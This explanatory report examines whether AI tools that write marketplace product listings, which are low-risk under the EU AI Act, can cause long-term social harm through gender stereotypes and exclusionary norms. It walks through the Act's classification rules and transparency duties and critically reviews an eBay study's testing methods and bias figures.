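# Whether AI products classed as low-risk under the EU AI Act can still cause long-term social harm

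## The risk tiers and the claim that they miss slow harm

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026 through a second law, the Digital Omnibus. The Act bans a few uses of AI and puts heavy duties on a short list of others. Most AI products that companies sell fall outside both groups and carry either a duty to disclose the use of AI or almost no duty. Some researchers argue that these products can still harm society slowly, through wording that millions of people read.

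One example is a tool that writes listings for an online marketplace. Someone selling a second-hand coat enters the title, brand, colour, size and department (men's or women's), and the tool returns a paragraph of sales copy that the seller can publish unedited. The tool runs on a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and may come from another company. Under the Act, the company that develops the tool and offers it under its own name is the provider, and a shop that uses it in its work is a deployer. A private person selling their own clothes is neither. A coat listing doesn't cost anyone a job or a loan, so if the tool does harm, it probably does so gradually.

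### The four levels

The European Commission's *AI Act* web page presents the law as a pyramid of four levels. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page uses the same pyramid and adds examples for the two lowest levels.

| Level | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring | A ban |
| High risk | Software that sorts CVs for recruiters | Strict requirements, including testing and human supervision |
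| Limited risk | Chatbots | Transparency duties |
| Minimal or no risk | Spam filters | Almost nothing |

The Digital Omnibus postponed the strict requirements in the second row until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

The pyramid simplifies the law. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, count three tiers in the legal text: unacceptable risks, high risks and "everything else". The European Commission's copy of *Recital 26*, part of the Act's preamble, also has no bottom level. It lists only prohibitions, requirements for high-risk systems and transparency obligations for certain systems. "Minimal risk" is therefore a label for whatever falls outside the listed categories. Calling a listing tool low-risk under the Act means that lawmakers did not put its use on a list, not that an authority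 examined it and found it harmless.

Officials give the impression that the remaining systems are harmless. The Council of the EU says that most AI systems "do not pose risks", and it places systems that generate content under limited risk. *Risk levels*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists personalised product suggestions and customer service chatbots among the applications that present no particular risks. These are commercial applications similar to the listing tool.

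### Purpose, probability and severity

A system's risk tier depends largely on what its provider sells it for. Kaminski and Selbst trace this to the Act's roots in EU product-safety law, which also covers toys and lifts. Under that law, manufacturers must show that a product meets essential safety requirements before it goes on sale, and it is hard to judge whether a product is safe without knowing how people will use it. The Act's drafters applied the same idea to software. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

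The same language model can therefore be used in two products with very different legal duties. Software that ranks job applicants falls under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, while a tool that describes coats does not. A disclaimer in the terms of service will not always keep a product out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider markets it as good for everything and does not consistently rule out the high-risk uses. A provider could not rely on a written exclusion if its sales examples promoted those same uses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

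Suppose one listing tool calls every girl's garment flattering and every boy's garment tough, while a rival tool describes the fabric. Oddly, this method puts both in the same risk tier because they have the same purpose.

Under Article 3 of the Act, risk depends on both how likely harm is and how serious it would be, but the article gives no formula for combining the two and no unit of counting. The unit matters a great deal for slow harm. An assessor could count a single coat listing, whose severity is so slight that the risk is close to zero at any probability. The assessor could also count every listing that a large marketplace publishes over ten years, in which case the slight effects might add up, or they might fade and cancel out. Kaminski and Selbst make the related criticism that predicting and measuring harm in this way can work well for physical safety but poorly for human rights.

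EU lawmakers did consider harm to society. Recital 5, in the text published by the Council of the EU, lists "societal" harm among the kinds that AI may cause, along with physical, psychological and economic harm. Article 3 also mentions negative effects on "the society as a whole", but in its definition of systemic risk, which concerns the most capable general-purpose models and not the products that other companies build on them. The test for a stand-alone product is narrower. According to recital 52, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, such a product is high-risk if its intended purpose poses a high risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights and its use falls in one of the areas that the Act specifies. Fundamental rights are a broad category that includes non-discrimination, but a tool used outside the specified areas still fails the second condition, whatever its effects.

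### The 2025 claim and its vocabulary

The claim in dispute comes from Kelly, Tahaei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Gender Bias in AI-Generated Product Descriptions*, a study of text that two language models wrote for eBay. The researchers write that AI-written product descriptions "may initially seem to pose minimal or limited risk" under laws such as the AI Act. But the descriptions can contain exclusionary norms and stereotypes, which the researchers believe demonstrates "the potential for long-term, negative effects on people's perceptions, ideals, and actions".

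The paper makes this claim tentatively, using the word "potential", in its discussion section after the results. The researchers, one of whom worked at eBay, ask other researchers to take commercial uses of AI seriously as places to look for bias. They do not accuse the EU of misclassifying anything or ask for new legal duties.

*Collective Societal Risks*, published later by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues more broadly that EU rules respond mainly to illegal content and clear individual harm, and so miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems. Heidi Lund, the agency adviser who wrote it, cites recommendation, ranking and nudging, which steer what people see and choose, but not generated sales copy. She too proposes no new legislation.

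An exclusionary norm is wording that presents one group or way of life as normal and so leaves others out. The standard example comes from *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), an early catalogue of such risks by a team mostly at DeepMind. A user asks what a family is, and the model replies that it is a man and a woman who get married and have children. The answer contains no insult and correctly describes many families, but it leaves out single parents, same-sex couples and couples without children. The eBay descriptions contain more minor cases, such as a size 4 dress advertised as "a great fit for most". A reviewer objected that size 4 does not fit most people and that the phrase could make other buyers feel excluded.

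Weidinger and colleagues also explain why a model writes this way. Developers train it to reproduce patterns in existing text, including social norms. The way a system chooses words can then exaggerate those norms. If it always picks the most probable next word, a phrase that is only slightly more common than its alternatives in the training text can appear every time in the output. Weidinger and colleagues also warn of what they call value lock-in, where a model trained on the language of one period may keep repeating that period's norms after society has moved on. For a listing tool, this would depend on how often the provider replaces or retrains the model.

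A stereotype is a generalisation that ties a group to a trait, role, activity or object. Kelly and colleagues found that their models linked women's sunglasses with running errands and lounging, and men's with hiking and the beach. Some stereotypes are plain from a single text, such as a beer sign that the tool recommends for a "man cave". Others, which Weidinger and colleagues call distributional, appear only across many texts, because each sentence looks harmless and the pattern lies in how often a model repeats the association. A seller who reads one draft before publishing it has almost no chance of noticing that the tool seldom links women's sunglasses with hiking.

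Exclusionary norms and stereotypes are both forms of what researchers call representational harm, which is harm done by how a text or image portrays a group. Allocative harm occurs when people unfairly lose out on a resource or an opportunity, such as a job, a loan or a public service. Recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, all listed in Annex III, carry a risk of allocative harm. The Digital Omnibus, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), acknowledges that harmful bias can also arise in AI systems outside the high-risk list. Its example, software that scores applications for permits and licences, also concerns allocative harm.

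Kelly and colleagues describe their own work as a study of representational harm. They mention that a tool could also cause allocative harm if it wrote more persuasive copy for some groups' products than for others', since sales could then differ, but they did not measure sales.

The last term, societal harm, means harm to an interest that society shares, and it may exist even where no single person can show an injury. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, gives the example of a biased facial recognition system. A person the system treats wrongly because of skin colour suffers individual harm, and the sum of such cases is collective harm. But everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally, and the system damages that interest too. Smuha argues that societal harm tends to appear late and to come from widespread,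 repeated practice. That makes its cause hard to prove, and the harm to each person may be too small to be worth a complaint.

Smuha's description of late, cumulative harm closely fits the worry about listings, but this does not show that the harm exists. The description would fit any harm that leaves few traces, and it would also fit an imagined one. Her cases are facial recognition, voter manipulation and automated help with public decisions, where injury to individuals is much easier to see than in a coat listing.

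### Four links

To get from a sentence about sunglasses to long-term harm that the rules fail to prevent, four things have to be true:

1. The tool's output contains exclusionary norms or stereotypes.
2. People who read that output change in what they believe, want or do.
3. Those changes persist and add up, across readers and over years.
4. No other law, and no practice on the company's side, already prevents this.

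The argument depends on all four links, so moderate confidence in each leaves little confidence in the whole. Someone who gave each link a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the whole argument about 24 per cent. A defender of the claim can fairly reply that "can cause harm" means only that harm is possible, which does not depend on such odds. That possibility is enough to justify more research, but a regulator considering a new duty would also want to know how likely and how large the harm is.

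Kelly and colleagues measured only the first link, but their evidence on it is direct because they examined descriptions from models that eBay had used in production. They did not compare these descriptions with listings written by people, a comparison they suggest for later research. It matters because human sellers stereotype too. The paper cites earlier research on Amazon, which found that listings for toys marketed to girls more often stressed creativity and compassion, while listings for boys' toys stressed problem solving. A tool that only repeats what sellers would have written anyway keeps this pattern going but adds little to it, so the case against the tool is better if it makes the pattern stronger or more uniform.

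For the second link, the researchers rely on other people's work, chiefly a survey of how language and culture shape each other and a review of sexualised images of women in the media. Neither concerns product descriptions. Seeing a film or an advertising campaign is also different from reading a product description, which a shopper may only skim for details such as size. The study has no data on the third link because it examined what the models wrote and did not follow any readers.

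The researchers do not address the fourth link, and a low risk tier does not settle it. A tool that escapes the Act's heavy duties must still obey every other law that applies to it. The European Commission likewise warns in its draft guidelines that appearing among the examples does not make a system's use lawful. A marketplace could also test and correct its listing tool voluntarily.

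## How to classify a marketing text generator under the Act

Under the AI Act, a provider first decides for itself whether its system is high-risk, and national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, oversee that decision. For the listing tool, the provider asks, in order, whether it is an AI system, whether Article 5 bans it, whether Article 6 makes it high-risk, whether Article 50 requires transparency, and which other duties apply.

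Two sets of European Commission guidelines help with the classification. Neither is binding, and the one on high-risk systems is still a draft. The Commission published that draft on 19 May 2026. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a note for the law firm DLA Piper, reported that the consultation would run until 23 July and that the final text was due by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the Commission could still change the high-risk examples used below.

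The other set, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), explains Article 50. According to *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Commission approved the content on 20 July and left formal adoption until all the translations were ready. The guidelines apply only from formal adoption. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, now offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted. It gives 20 July as the publication date but no date for adoption.

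### Whether it is an AI system, and who answers for it

Article 3, as quoted in the European Commission's draft, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", including content. A tool built on a language model easily meets this definition. A simpler program that inserts the brand, colour and size into a fixed sentence probably doesn't, because a person wrote the sentence and the program infers nothing. If that person put "perfect for busy mums" in the template, the phrase would appear in every listing and the AI Act would not apply to it.

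The marketplace counts as the provider of its tool even if it charges nothing, and the employees of a shop that uses the tool are not themselves deployers. The European Commission adds in its transparency guidelines that a company is not a deployer if it hires an advertising agency and takes no part in deciding whether or how the agency uses AI. A marketplace that only displays listings other people wrote with AI is not a deployer either.

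Private sellers are exempt from the deployer's duties only while their activity is purely personal. The Commission treats any activity that regularly brings someone an economic benefit as professional. On that reading, someone who sells used clothes every week for extra income is a deployer, but someone clearing out a wardrobe is not.

### The bans in Article 5

Two of the bans in Article 5 could in principle apply to sales copy. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The other covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, by design or in effect, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The manipulation ban also requires that the system appreciably impair people's ability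 to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.

Ordinary marketing copy does not meet several of these conditions. A shopper who pays €40 for a coat because the listing called it flattering may regret it, but the harm is small and sellers have long used the technique. Under Recital 29 of the Act, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are also not in themselves harmful manipulation.

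The same recital refers to "harms that may be accumulated over time", so someone could argue that thousands of stereotyped listings add up to a significant harm. But Article 5 still requires distorted behaviour that leads to the harm, while the argument about eBay's descriptions mainly concerns what readers come to regard as normal.

A marketing text generator could come much closer to being banned if it inferred that a shopper was in debt and then wrote urgent messages to get that person to borrow for a purchase they could not afford. The vulnerability, the distorted decision and the financial harm would all be easier to identify. Summaries of the Act can make the bans look broader than they are. The European Commission's questions-and-answers page, for example, lists "manipulation" among the prohibited practices without mentioning the threshold of significant harm.

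The Digital Omnibus added bans on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026 and don't affect a tool that writes marketing text for coats.

### Article 6 and the high-risk list

A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through product law, when the AI is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. A marketing text generator is neither a regulated product nor a safety component of one.

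The second way a system can be high-risk is through Annex III, which the European Commission describes as an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Retail is not one of these areas, and describing goods for sale is not a listed use, so the listing tool is not high-risk.

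That makes Article 6(3) irrelevant to it. This exception is for systems that do have an Annex III use but don't materially influence a decision. The provider can claim it if the system meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
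- it prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their preferences, reliability or behaviour. In the Commission's reading, a provider can't claim the exception by arguing that its system poses little risk for a reason outside the four conditions, but a system that meets one of them may qualify even though certain risks remain.

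On its questions-and-answers page, the European Commission presents the Act's answer to bias as requirements for high-risk systems, including representative data for training and testing and measures to detect and correct bias. Because a listing tool is not on the high-risk list, its provider has none of these duties under the Act. The provider may sell the tool without checking it for stereotypes, for example by testing whether changing the department field from "men's" to "women's" alters what the tool writes about the same coat.

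### Article 50: marks for machines, labels for people

Article 50 contains four transparency duties. The one on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation doesn't apply to a tool that reads only product details, but the other three may.

Under Article 50(1), providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. Someone who reads a finished listing is not interacting with the tool, because the seller published the text. It is less clear whether a seller who uses a form with a "generate" button is interacting with it. The European Commission accepts that a single prompt and reply can be an interaction, but it excludes text auto-completion and single-turn route planners. This uncertainty has little practical effect, because the duty doesn't apply where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably observant person, and a button reading "write with AI"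 should make it obvious.

Article 50(2) clearly applies. It requires the provider to mark generated text in a way that software can read, and to make a means of detecting the mark available. The mark can be a watermark, metadata, a fingerprint or a log entry, so a shopper may not see it. The provider can use a mark built in by the supplier of the underlying model, but remains responsible for showing that it meets the standard, which depends on technical feasibility, cost and the state of the art.

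The provider doesn't have to mark minor changes, such as grammar corrections to a description the seller wrote. The Commission also exempts translation. If the tool rewrites the seller's plain sentences in a new style and changes their meaning, the provider must mark the result. Very short outputs are also exempt, and the Commission's examples include image captions and alt text (the description that screen readers read to blind users). A caption tool could therefore repeat the same stereotype on every photograph without its provider having to mark any of the captions.

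A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, gives providers one way to show they comply. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the code generally requires several layers of machine-readable marking. A company that doesn't sign the code must show compliance by other means.

The visible label is a separate duty that falls on the deployer. Article 50(4) requires it for deepfakes, which can only be images, audio or video, and for text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. A coat listing is published and conveys facts, but the cut of a coat is not a matter of public interest. The Commission gives product descriptions and advertisements as examples of text that needs no label.

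The example, however, covers only descriptions without claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. If the tool adds that the coat is "kind to the planet", the shop may have to label the text as AI-generated. It can avoid the label if a person reviews the substance, including the facts, and a named person or company takes editorial responsibility. A quick spelling check is not enough. This is an odd result when the concern is long-term social harm, because a claim about what women are like can't trigger the label.

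Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority. A shopper could therefore report a missing mark under Article 50, but not a stereotype in the text.

### What a label leaves untouched

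Article 50 deals with where content comes from. The European Commission describes its purpose as reducing deception, impersonation, misinformation, fraud and manipulation at scale, and helping people make informed decisions. A provider can meet its duty in full while the tool describes women's sunglasses as suited to errands and men's as suited to mountain climbing, because marking the text as AI-generated doesn't change its wording.

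A label also does not affect whether the content is lawful. The Commission gives the example of a deepfake that infringes a trademark even though it is labelled. The same reasoning applies to copy that breaks advertising or discrimination law.

Marks could still help indirectly. The Commission names independent researchers among the people who should benefit from them. If marks remain in published listings, a researcher could separate AI-written listings from human ones on a live marketplace and compare how each describes goods for women and men. The eBay study lacks that comparison. But the marks may not remain, because metadata can be lost when a seller copies and pastes plain text, and the Commission only encourages marketplaces to preserve marks.

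Retailers have objected to visible labels on images. *AI-Generated Ads Should Be Exempt From EU Transparency Rules, Retail Association Says* (2026), a Reuters report in *Claims Journal*, describes a letter that EuroCommerce sent in June 2026 to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. EuroCommerce is a trade association whose members include Amazon, H&M, Inditex and Ikea. Its director general, Christel Delberghe, asked Virkkunen to exclude AI-generated advertisements from the definition of a deepfake if they are not meant to mislead. Delberghe's examples were an artificial living room that shows off a sofa and product pictures that a retailer has enhanced. She argued that retailers would otherwise have to label so much content that the labels would lose their value to consumers.

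The argument about dilution is reasonable, since people tend to stop noticing a warning that appears everywhere. The companies making it also have money at stake. Reuters reported that Zalando, a German online retailer, said AI had cut its content production costs by 90 per cent.

The July guidelines give EuroCommerce part of what it wanted. An image of a real product against an AI-generated background is not a deepfake if the advertisement is unlikely to mislead people about the product, so the sofa in its artificial living room should need no label. But the European Commission did not make the advertiser's intention the test, so an image that makes a product look better than it is can be a deepfake even if nobody meant to deceive. Advertisements have no general exemption. The exchange concerned only pictures, and an exemption for them would not have affected listing text, which seldom needs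 a label anyway.

### What remains: literacy and voluntary codes

Article 4 covers AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. The 2024 version required providers and deployers to take measures so that their staff had enough of both. The Digital Omnibus amended the article, but the Commission's transparency guidelines, approved after lawmakers had adopted the amendment, still refer to literacy requirements for providers and deployers. Training could help a shop's staff notice a loaded phrase in a draft. It would help less with patterns that appear only across thousands of texts, and Article 4 sets no standard for the text itself.

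Under Article 95, the EU's AI Office and the member states are to encourage and facilitate codes of conduct for "voluntary application". These codes can cover AI systems in the lower tiers, and they may include assessing and preventing negative effects on vulnerable groups and on gender equality. *The Gender Code* (2025) reads the article as asking developers to assess the effects of their systems on gender equality. That reading has some basis in the text, but the article's instruction is not addressed to developers.

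A provider that never joins a code of conduct or makes an assessment does not breach Article 95. The article encourages developers to make such an assessment and gives public bodies a reason to promote one, but presenting it as a requirement would overstate the Act's protection against stereotyped copy.

### Dates in force in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus changed several deadlines. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, gives the dates as of October 2026.

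| Date | What starts to apply | Effect on a listing tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original bans | Articles 4 and 5 apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including Article 50 | New tools must mark their output from the start |
| 2 December 2026 | The marking duty for generators already on the market before 2 August 2026, and the bans added by the Omnibus | Older tools must now mark their output too |
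| 2 December 2027 | Rules for Annex III systems | None, unless the provider gives the tool a listed use |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | None |

The grace period for older tools has just ended. Providers don't have to mark text their tools generated before 2 August 2026. The rule for visible labels is stricter because it depends on the date of publication. If a shop generated a text on a matter of public interest in July and published it in September, the text needs a label unless the human review exception applies.

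The high-risk dates could matter later to a company that extends its tool. Those dates were delayed partly because technical standards were missing. Marcelin notes that the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and that the others were still in development.

### Changing one fact at a time

If the marketplace turns its tool into a shopping chatbot that answers buyers' questions, buyers interact directly with AI. The European Commission lists e-commerce chatbots among the systems covered by Article 50(1). The provider must build in a notice that appears by the start of the first conversation, unless it is obvious to buyers that they are talking to a machine. If the chatbot can also place orders or negotiate as an agent, it must disclose on whose behalf it is acting. The chatbot is still not high-risk. If a buyer asks for a present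 for a six-year-old girl and is offered only toy kitchens, the Act gives the buyer a right to know that the advice came from AI, but no right to better advice.

If the tool generates an image of a synthetic fashion model wearing the coat, the provider must mark the image, and the shop that uses it will probably have to add a visible label. The definition of a deepfake covers content that resembles "existing" persons or objects, but the Commission extends this to people who could plausibly exist, so a realistic image of an invented model can qualify. The Commission also says that a video of a realistic synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product does not qualify for the lighter labelling rules that apply to evidently creative works.

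The shop's only additional duty as deployer is to disclose that the woman in the picture is artificial. If every synthetic model on the site is young, thin and white, the Act doesn't require the shop to say so or to vary the models, even though this may be a clearer case of an exclusionary norm than anything in the marketing text.

An AI system used for job advertisements can be high-risk. Annex III lists AI for recruitment or selection and names the placing of targeted job advertisements, because targeting determines who hears about a vacancy. The European Commission would always treat such a system as high-risk if it relies on profiling. Without profiling, the system is still high-risk if it meaningfully conditions access to jobs or can lead to a risk of discrimination. Placing an advertisement for nurses on a nursing website falls outside the high-risk class, because anyone who visits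 the site can see it. A general campaign that praises the employer without advertising a vacancy also falls outside.

Drafting the text of a job advertisement probably also falls outside Annex III. In its draft guidelines, the Commission excludes a closely similar tool, one that only flags non-inclusive or discriminatory wording in job advertisements, because its purpose is not to recruit or select anyone. The same reasoning should apply to a tool that only writes the text, although the final guidelines could differ.

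This line is hard to defend by effects alone. An algorithm that hides a vacancy from women prevents them from applying, and an advertisement for a "dominant" engineer who will "fight for results" may discourage some women who see it. The targeting algorithm would be high-risk and the text generator that wrote the advertisement probably would not, although the lost opportunity could be the same. The distinction does have a practical basis, because targeting excludes people without their knowledge, while anyone who sees the advertisement can complain about its wording.

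Annex III classes as high-risk AI systems whose providers intend them to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. A tool sold to parties for writing persuasive messages to voters would fit that description, and the high-risk rules would apply to it from December 2027. The duty to label text on matters of public interest already applies, unless someone with editorial responsibility has properly reviewed it.

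Credit offers need a similar distinction. Annex III covers systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score. A tool that writes "spread the cost over twelve months" beneath a sofa, or shows that line to every visitor, doesn't evaluate anyone's creditworthiness. If the tool estimates which visitors can repay and offers credit only to them, it begins to do so. It would also be profiling them, so the provider couldn't use the exception in Article 6(3). The draft guidelines exclude from this category a system that assesses companies from their balance sheets and doesn't assess individuals' personal finances.

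A deployer, as well as the provider, can make a system high-risk by changing its purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer that does so can take on the provider's duties. For example, if a shop adapted a tool it had bought to write listings so that it summarised job applications and scored the applicants, the shop would become responsible for a high-risk system.

### Common classification errors

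Human approval doesn't affect whether a tool has an Annex III use, although a seller who reads every draft before publication may catch mistakes. The European Commission says a provider can't turn a high-risk system into a low-risk one by requiring human involvement. Under Article 50(4), human review can remove the need to label public-interest text, but it doesn't remove the need to label a deepfake or the provider's duty to mark generated text.

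The opposite mistake is to treat everything in a sensitive area as high-risk. Software that schedules job interviews is used in recruitment, but the Commission would exempt it because the task is purely logistical. A company that reads only the heading "employment" would put this scheduler in the same class as software that ranks applicants.

Splitting a product into modules doesn't keep it from being classed as high-risk either. Suppose one module writes ten versions of a job advertisement, a second predicts which people will respond to each, and a third places them. The provider might call the first module a harmless text generator, but under the draft guidelines, an authority would assess the combined system if the modules work together towards a high-risk purpose.

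Companies can also confuse the two duties in Article 50. An invisible watermark on an AI-generated image of a fashion model satisfies the provider's duty if it meets the technical requirements, but the shop still needs a label that people can see without special software. A marketplace can similarly misjudge its own role, since it may only host other people's listings and still be the provider of the tool that wrote them.

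Outdated summaries can also cause errors. The European Commission gave August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules on its questions-and-answers page, though it already wanted more time. A company that relies on that date may prepare too early for duties it doesn't have and miss the marking duty that now applies to its listing tool.

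## How to test generated copy for exclusionary norms and stereotypes

A marketplace can test its listing tool by reading a large sample of the listings the tool has already written. It can also give the tool two versions of the same product, changing only the department, and compare the results. Kelly and colleagues did both for eBay, in what appears to be the most detailed published test of product descriptions. GPT-3.5 wrote some of the descriptions in September 2023, and a model that eBay had trained further on e-commerce text wrote the rest in July 2024. The rates in this study may not hold for the tools that marketplaces use in late 2026.

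### From 10,000 descriptions to 120

The researchers began with 10,000 randomly chosen English product descriptions that GPT-3.5 had written and sellers had posted on eBay. Clothing, shoes and accessories made up 22 per cent of them, and the rest ranged from sports cards to car parts.

Twenty annotators who evaluated AI-generated text full-time divided the descriptions among themselves. They checked each one for toxic language, stereotyping or objectification, exclusionary norms, and any other potential bias. Under the guidelines, they were to count only what the model had added. A blouse "made for women's regular sizes" was acceptable because the seller had entered "regular" as the size type, but a vintage Yahtzee game described as fun for "mom, dad, and the kids" was unacceptable because the seller hadn't mentioned families. Any tester needs a rule like this to avoid blaming the tool for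 the seller's words.

The guidelines also told annotators to flag a description if in doubt, and they flagged 7,527 of the 10,000. Some of these flags came from misunderstandings. For example, annotators treated any statement about whom a product suited as an exclusionary norm, even "great for any baseball fan". Experts could not review 7,527 descriptions, so the researchers had GPT-4o, a later model, check them first. It was given much the same questions, with extra examples to prevent the same mistakes, and this reduced the flagged descriptions to 120.

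Four reviewers then read 30 descriptions each and commented freely. They worked in diversity and inclusion or in AI red teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. The researchers sorted the comments into categories. They had asked about bias against any group, but most comments concerned gender, so all six final categories are about gender. The reviewers also noticed a statue of Jesus sold as a "perfect gift for any religious individual" and a shirt whose colour "will complement your skin tone", but the researchers did not measure how often such phrases occur.

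Each text had only one annotator, and each of the 120 had only one expert, so nobody can calculate how often two readers would have agreed. This is a serious gap because the judgements are so subjective. The annotators were also a narrow group, since all twenty described themselves as white and nineteen were under 35. A marketplace that repeats the exercise could first have several people read the same few hundred texts and see where they disagree.

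Neither the annotators nor Perspective API, a common toxicity detector, found any toxic language in the 10,000 descriptions. A marketplace that checked its tool only for slurs and insults would have found nothing wrong.

### What the screening could have missed

GPT-4o discarded 7,407 of the texts that annotators had flagged. As a check, the study's first author read 200 randomly chosen texts that GPT-4o had not flagged and found no bias in any of them.

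Finding no biased texts in a random sample of 200 discarded ones can't rule out, by the usual 95 per cent standard, that about 1.5 per cent of all the discarded texts were biased. At that rate, a sample of 200 would still contain no biased texts about one time in twenty. That would mean some 110 biased texts were missed, nearly as many as GPT-4o kept. GPT-4o was also never given the 2,473 texts that the annotators had passed.

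The researchers' later counts suggest that the screening missed some exclusionary texts. In a larger sample from the same model and month, phrases such as "designed for women" appeared in 8.6 per cent of descriptions of clothing, shoes and accessories. At that rate, the original 10,000 texts would contain about 190 exclusionary descriptions from these phrases alone, more than the 120 texts the experts saw. The annotators or GPT-4o must have let through many texts that the researchers later counted as exclusionary. The 120 texts gave the experts good examples, but they are a poor guide to how common the problem is.

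### Counting phrases in 50,000 descriptions

To measure frequency, Kelly and colleagues randomly sampled 50,000 descriptions from each model's real use on eBay. They counted set phrases for some categories and ran a separate experiment for others.

| Category | Measure | GPT-3.5 | eBay's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body size assumptions | Phrases such as "fits most men", in clothing descriptions | 10.1% | 14.3% |
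| Target group exclusion | Phrases such as "designed for women", in clothing, shoes and accessories | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Target group assumptions | A gendered buyer assumed for a product with no gender in its data | 43 texts | 45 texts |
| Bias in advertised features | Software guesses the department from the wording | Over 90% correct | Over 90% correct |
| Product–activity associations | The same experiment | Over 90% correct | Over 90% correct |
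| Persuasion disparities | Calls to action, men's products v women's | 27.0% v 21.5% | 24.2% v 21.3% |

The 14.3 per cent is a share of clothing descriptions only. Men's and women's clothing accounted for 4,057 of the 50,000 texts from eBay's own model, so the body-size phrases appeared in about 580 texts, or 1.2 per cent of the sample. The 120 texts left after screening also made up 1.2 per cent of their sample, but they covered every kind of bias and came from the other model. The same paper could thus be cited as evidence that 75 per cent, 14 per cent or 1.2 per cent of eBay's AI-written descriptions are potentially biased. A prevalence figure means little without knowing how bias was measured and which texts were counted.

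The researchers read 50 flagged descriptions for each phrase on the list and found no false alarms, but the list can't catch wording that nobody put on it. It includes "fit for most women" but would miss "a great fit for most", the phrase a reviewer had objected to about a size 4 dress. It also leaves out "show off your curves", yet it includes "all shapes" and "all bodies", which a copywriter might choose to welcome larger buyers. The reviewers' complaint makes most sense for second-hand clothes, because the seller usually has each garment in only one size, which plainly won't fit everybody.

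These phrases were almost as common in descriptions of men's clothing as in those of women's, although the researchers classify them as gender bias. GPT-3.5 used them in 10.7 per cent of descriptions of women's clothing and 9.4 per cent of men's, a difference that could be due to chance. For eBay's own model, the figures were 14.3 and 14.2 per cent. The count is much better evidence of exclusionary norms about body size than of unequal treatment of women. References to "curves" were specific to women's clothing, but the count did not include them.

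Wrong assumptions about the buyer were rare, with 43 cases for GPT-3.5, or less than 0.1 per cent of its descriptions. The model assumed women or girls would want dolls, jewellery and microwaves, and men would want tools, flasks and motorcycle decorations. Baby bottles for busy mothers and beer signs for the "man cave" are the easiest examples to grasp, but such assumptions were much less common than careless wording about body size. At the same rate, a marketplace that generated a million similar listings would still publish about 860 with wrong assumptions about the buyer.

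### Changing only the department

Comparing men's and women's listings directly confuses differences in wording with differences in the products. If more of the men's clothes are sportswear, "comfort" will appear more often in men's listings even without any stereotype. Kelly and colleagues avoided this problem with counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ in only one attribute. They took 50 products from the descriptions their reviewers had highlighted and copied each one with the gender switched. Each model then generated 500 descriptions per pair, or 25,000 in total.

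The researchers hid gendered words such as "boy" and "ladies" and trained a simple classifier to predict which version of the product each text described. The classifier used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and it was right more than 90 per cent of the time for each set, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. For one pair of children's jeans, "adventure", "toughest" and "lasting" pointed to a boy, while "dressy", "silhouette" and "flattering" pointed to a girl. The product details were otherwise identical, so the department must have caused the difference.

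This is the best evidence in the study that the tool stereotypes, but the 90 per cent figure measures how easily software can tell the texts apart, not how stereotyped they are. If a model always wrote "blouse" for women and "shirt" for men, a classifier could be right every time using one fairly harmless word. The list of words the classifier relies on matters more than the score, and a person has to read it. Anyone repeating the test should also score the classifier on texts it has not seen, because 500 short texts contain thousands of word pairs and software can memorise them.

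The choice of products also limits the result. The 50 pairs came from descriptions that had already attracted attention, so we can't infer from them how strongly the tool would stereotype a random item. With little extra effort, a marketplace could draw its pairs at random from its catalogue.

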